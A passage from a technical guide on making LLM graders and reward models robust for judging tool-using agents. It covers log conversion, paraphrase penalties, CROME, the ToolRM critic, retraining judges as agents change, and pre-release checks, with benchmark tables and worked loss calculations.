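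Yu and colleagues remove these identifiers because they are random strings. This is usually harmless, but if the booking agent checks two rooms at once and the results come back in the opposite order, only the identifiers show which room is free. Replacing them with short labels such as "call 1" would remove the noise and still link each result to its call.

The script should also pass malformed calls through unchanged, because they are the agent's mistakes and removing them makes the run look better than it was. *ACLArena* and Li and colleagues discard calls that a program can't read, which is sensible when preparing training data but not when a grader has to judge the run.

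A simple layout may also lose the structure of a run. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reduces every run to an ordered list of items, each with a role and some content. This can hide which agent made a mistake. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) has a field in each event for such information, including the agent, the branch of the run and the step that led to the event.

A script can catch the worst losses by checking that the converted text has as many calls and results as the original. Some pipelines, such as the one in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, also compress the run during conversion, so developers should test the converted text before and after compression.

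### Penalizing different scores for the same content

If conversion doesn't help enough, the developer can train the grader to care less about form. Wu and colleagues did this with paraphrases. They took chat answers with human ratings and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each answer. They then trained a scalar grader to minimize

( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

where s is the human rating, ỹ is the paraphrase and α is 10. The first term is the ordinary loss for learning ratings. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase.

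Suppose people rated an answer 3, and the grader scores it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.6. The first term, the squared error against the human rating, is 0.04. The second, which penalizes the gap between the two scores, is 10 × 0.36 = 3.6, so training mostly pulls the scores together. Plain data augmentation instead treats the paraphrase as another answer rated 3. Its loss is only 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and it doesn't compare the two scores directly.

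The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench and on the transformed versions in reWordBench. The last three columns show how many points each grader lost on the transformed items.

| Items | Original: ordinary → penalized | Transformed: ordinary → penalized | Drop, ordinary | Drop, augmentation | Drop, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
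| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

The penalty reduced the drop more than augmentation did in every category, but a drop can also shrink because the grader got worse on the originals. On reasoning items, the drop shrank by 4.9 points, 3.2 from better accuracy on transformed items and 1.7 from worse accuracy on the originals, which seems a good trade. On safety items, the penalized grader did worse on both versions, so its smaller drop is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain no explicit safety examples.

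The benefit carried over to transformations that the grader had never trained on. For reasoning, the average drop on all transformations other than paraphrasing shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the drop on paraphrases rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. The penalty may therefore make a grader rely less on surface cues in general, although none of the transformations was as large a change as moving from chat to tool logs.

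### CROME

If a paraphrase changes the content, the penalty trains the grader to ignore a real difference. CROME, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, instead adds two kinds of training pair.

To make causal pairs, a language model first lists what makes an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites the answer to be better or worse in only one of these ways, and the grader learns to prefer the better version. For the room booking, this could mean changing only the date.

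Neutral pairs contain two answers to some question, placed under an unrelated question and labelled as a tie. If the new question is about cooking pasta, neither booking reply answers it, so a courteous ending shouldn't earn either of them a higher score. With Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [ log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ) ]

This is smallest, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

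CROME raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma grader's accuracy from 80.6% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 60.0% to 67.9% on the transformed items, using extra pairs written by an open model. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, it improved robustness without reducing overall accuracy on the original inputs. The two methods used different models, training data and versions of the benchmark, so the results don't show which would do better in a direct comparison.

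Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, the error in what the grader learns depends mainly on the number of real quality attributes and only weakly on the number of superficial ones. The proof assumes that changing an answer's content doesn't change its superficial features. This assumption often fails in practice, since a clearer answer may well be longer. The neutral pairs are partly meant to deal with this problem.

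Of the several kinds of neutral pair, those using unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On the transformed items, the best kind tied the better answer with a version of the worse answer rewritten to have the same content as the better one. Tool logs allow a cleaner tie between answers with the same content, because a script can render one booking as both chat and JSON without changing its content. A developer could label the two versions as a tie or use the JSON version in place of the paraphrase in Wu and colleagues' loss. Either would link the scores of the two formats, which ordinary pairwise training doesn't do.

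Neither paper tested this, and it would backfire if the rendering loses information. If the right and wrong bookings have the same summary, training would push both scores towards that summary's score, and the grader would learn to ignore the date.

### Training a critic on rule-checked calls

These methods reduce a grader's sensitivity to form, but they don't teach it what a good tool call is. For that, Li and colleagues trained a family of critics called ToolRM, which is separate from Agarwal and colleagues' project of the same name. They made the training pairs without human labels:

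1. They collected runs from seven public datasets, converted them to the Hermes standard and split each run at every message from the agent.
2. They kept a message as a reference if its calls matched the tool descriptions and the next message reported no failure.
3. Five language models each wrote their own next message from the same history, and a program scored it against the reference.
4. They dropped histories for which all the scored messages were perfect or none was.
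5. From the rest, they selected 30,000 pairs of messages with different scores. The selection favoured complex calls and balanced the sources and the sizes of the score gaps.

A message scores 0 if it has a different number of calls from the reference or repeats a call. Otherwise, the program matches calls by tool name and computes the share of arguments with the same value. If the reference books room 4 for 12 March and a model books room 4 for 21 March, one of the two arguments matches and the score is 0.5. The rule takes little compute but is crude. A wrong date lowers the score as much as a misspelled note, and one harmless extra search reduces the score to 0.

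The critic reads the history and two messages, writes out its reasoning and picks the better message. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward of 1 for each correct choice. An earlier version that rated messages one at a time learned to imitate the distribution of scores instead of analysing the calls.

The test set has 2,983 pairs from BFCL tasks, which Li and colleagues excluded from training. The table shows accuracy in percent.

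| Grader | Kind | All pairs | Multi-turn pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | critic | 57.6 | 33.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | critic | 64.2 | 41.0 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | scalar | 70.2 | 59.8 |
| InternLM2 7B | scalar | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| ToolRM, based on the same Qwen3-4B | critic | 71.9 | 52.1 |

Training added 14.3 points and let a small model outperform much larger ones. The comparison with scalar graders is harder to interpret because critics are scored more strictly. A critic gets credit for a pair only if it chooses correctly in both orders, so random guessing would earn 25% for a critic and 50% for a scalar grader. Li and colleagues suggest that scalar graders may generalize better to tool use than critics without special training, but the stricter scoring could account for at least part of that difference.

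Accuracy was 4.6 points lower with randomly selected pairs. Using 40,000 pairs also worked less well than using 30,000, because the additional pairs were easier.

The practical gains were smaller. On a separate function-calling benchmark, choosing among 16 attempts with ToolRM scored 3.2 points higher than a single attempt, but only 1.3 points higher than choosing with the untrained critic. When the agent revised its calls after reading a critique, ToolRM's feedback raised the score by 11.4 points and the untrained critic's by 9.4, though ToolRM used about a third as many tokens. For most graders, the test used the same prompt template as training, so it shows that the critic can judge unfamiliar tasks but not that it can read an unfamiliar format.

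### When the agents change

A retrained grader can become outdated even if the format stays the same, because newer models write different answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this with hard math problems. They sorted nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. They trained three judges on answers from one group or the other, using three training methods.

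All nine judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. A mismatch between training and test answers explains this better than strong models' answers being harder to judge, because in eight of nine cases the judges trained on strong models' answers were more accurate on those than on weak models' answers.

The table shows changes in accuracy, in points, for judges trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a judge to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones. The last three columns compare updated judges with the original judge trained on weak models' answers.

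| Judge | Original judge, from weak to strong answers | Retrained from scratch, on strong answers | Trained further, on strong answers | Retrained from scratch, on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | +3.7 | −2.3 |

Retraining on the newer answers always helped and did little harm to performance on the older ones. Training the existing judge further, instead of starting from scratch, gave most of the benefit for two of the three judges and about half for the third.

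These results suggest retraining the judge when the agent changes rather than on a fixed schedule. Qwen2 7B was in the weak group, and Qwen2.5 7B, released three months later, was in the strong one, so a single release could make a judge outdated. When a new agent arrives, a developer can label a sample of its runs and train the judge further if its accuracy on them has fallen. During reinforcement learning, the agent changes without any release, and *The Verification Horizon* warns that the optimization itself widens the gap between a score and what people want.

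The sample should include new tasks as well as new answers. Singh and colleagues found that, in 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions they hadn't trained on, by up to 10.2 points. That is more than any judge lost from the change of models.

### Checks before release

A retrained grader needs another test on the formats it already handled. The paraphrase penalty lowered the score on original safety items by 5.7 points, and in *ToolPRMBench*, supervised training made a model worse at judging unfamiliar tools. Small losses take many pairs to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 chat pairs, a retrained grader misjudges 45 it used to get right and correctly judges 25 it used to get wrong, a drop of 2 points. McNemar's statistic is 20² / 70 = 5.7, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. With 200 pairs and the same rates, it would be only 1.1.

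A test on the new format should use tools or scaffolds that the grader has never seen. Holding out tasks isn't enough, as Hu and Chong's results show. Their grader reads a coding run and predicts whether the final patch passes the tests. It was right 78% of the time on the held-out 20% of software problems. The table shows this accuracy by problem source, alongside the accuracy of a grader that approves every run.

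| Source of problems | Approving every run (%) | SWE-Critix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 67.8 | 62.4 |
| SWE-Rebench | 65.5 | 78.4 |
| SWE-Smith | 66.1 | 81.5 |

On one source, the trained grader was worse than no grader, although all three sources were in its training data. Every run came from one model in one scaffold, OpenHands, so results in another scaffold could be worse still. Agents learn habits specific to their scaffold. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) trained one model on runs from the coding tool Claude Code and another on runs from OpenClaw. The first scored 24.2 to the second's 16.1 when tested in Claude Code, but the second led by 6.2 points in OpenClaw.

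A grader might adapt to its scaffold in the same way. Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on runs from two scaffolds, but their main selection tests used one of the same two. A developer with data from several scaffolds can train a trial version on all but one, test it on the omitted scaffold, and then train the final version on all of them.

The last check is whether the grader picks better work. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports three numbers for the same set of attempts: the success rate of a single attempt, the success rate of the attempts that the grader selects, and the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt, which is the most that any selector could reach. Together they show how much of the possible improvement the grader achieves:

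share achieved = (selected − single) / (best possible − single)

By this measure, Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain when it chose among four runs in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Success here has to be measured by the real outcome, not by another model's rating. In best-of-64 sampling and in training on the selected answers, answers obtained with Wu and colleagues' penalized grader beat those obtained with the ordinary one in up to 59% of comparisons. The result changed little when they controlled for length, but the judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases and may share some of the grader's preferences. For the booking agent, a program can check the calendar and count how many of the selected attempts booked the right room for 12 March.
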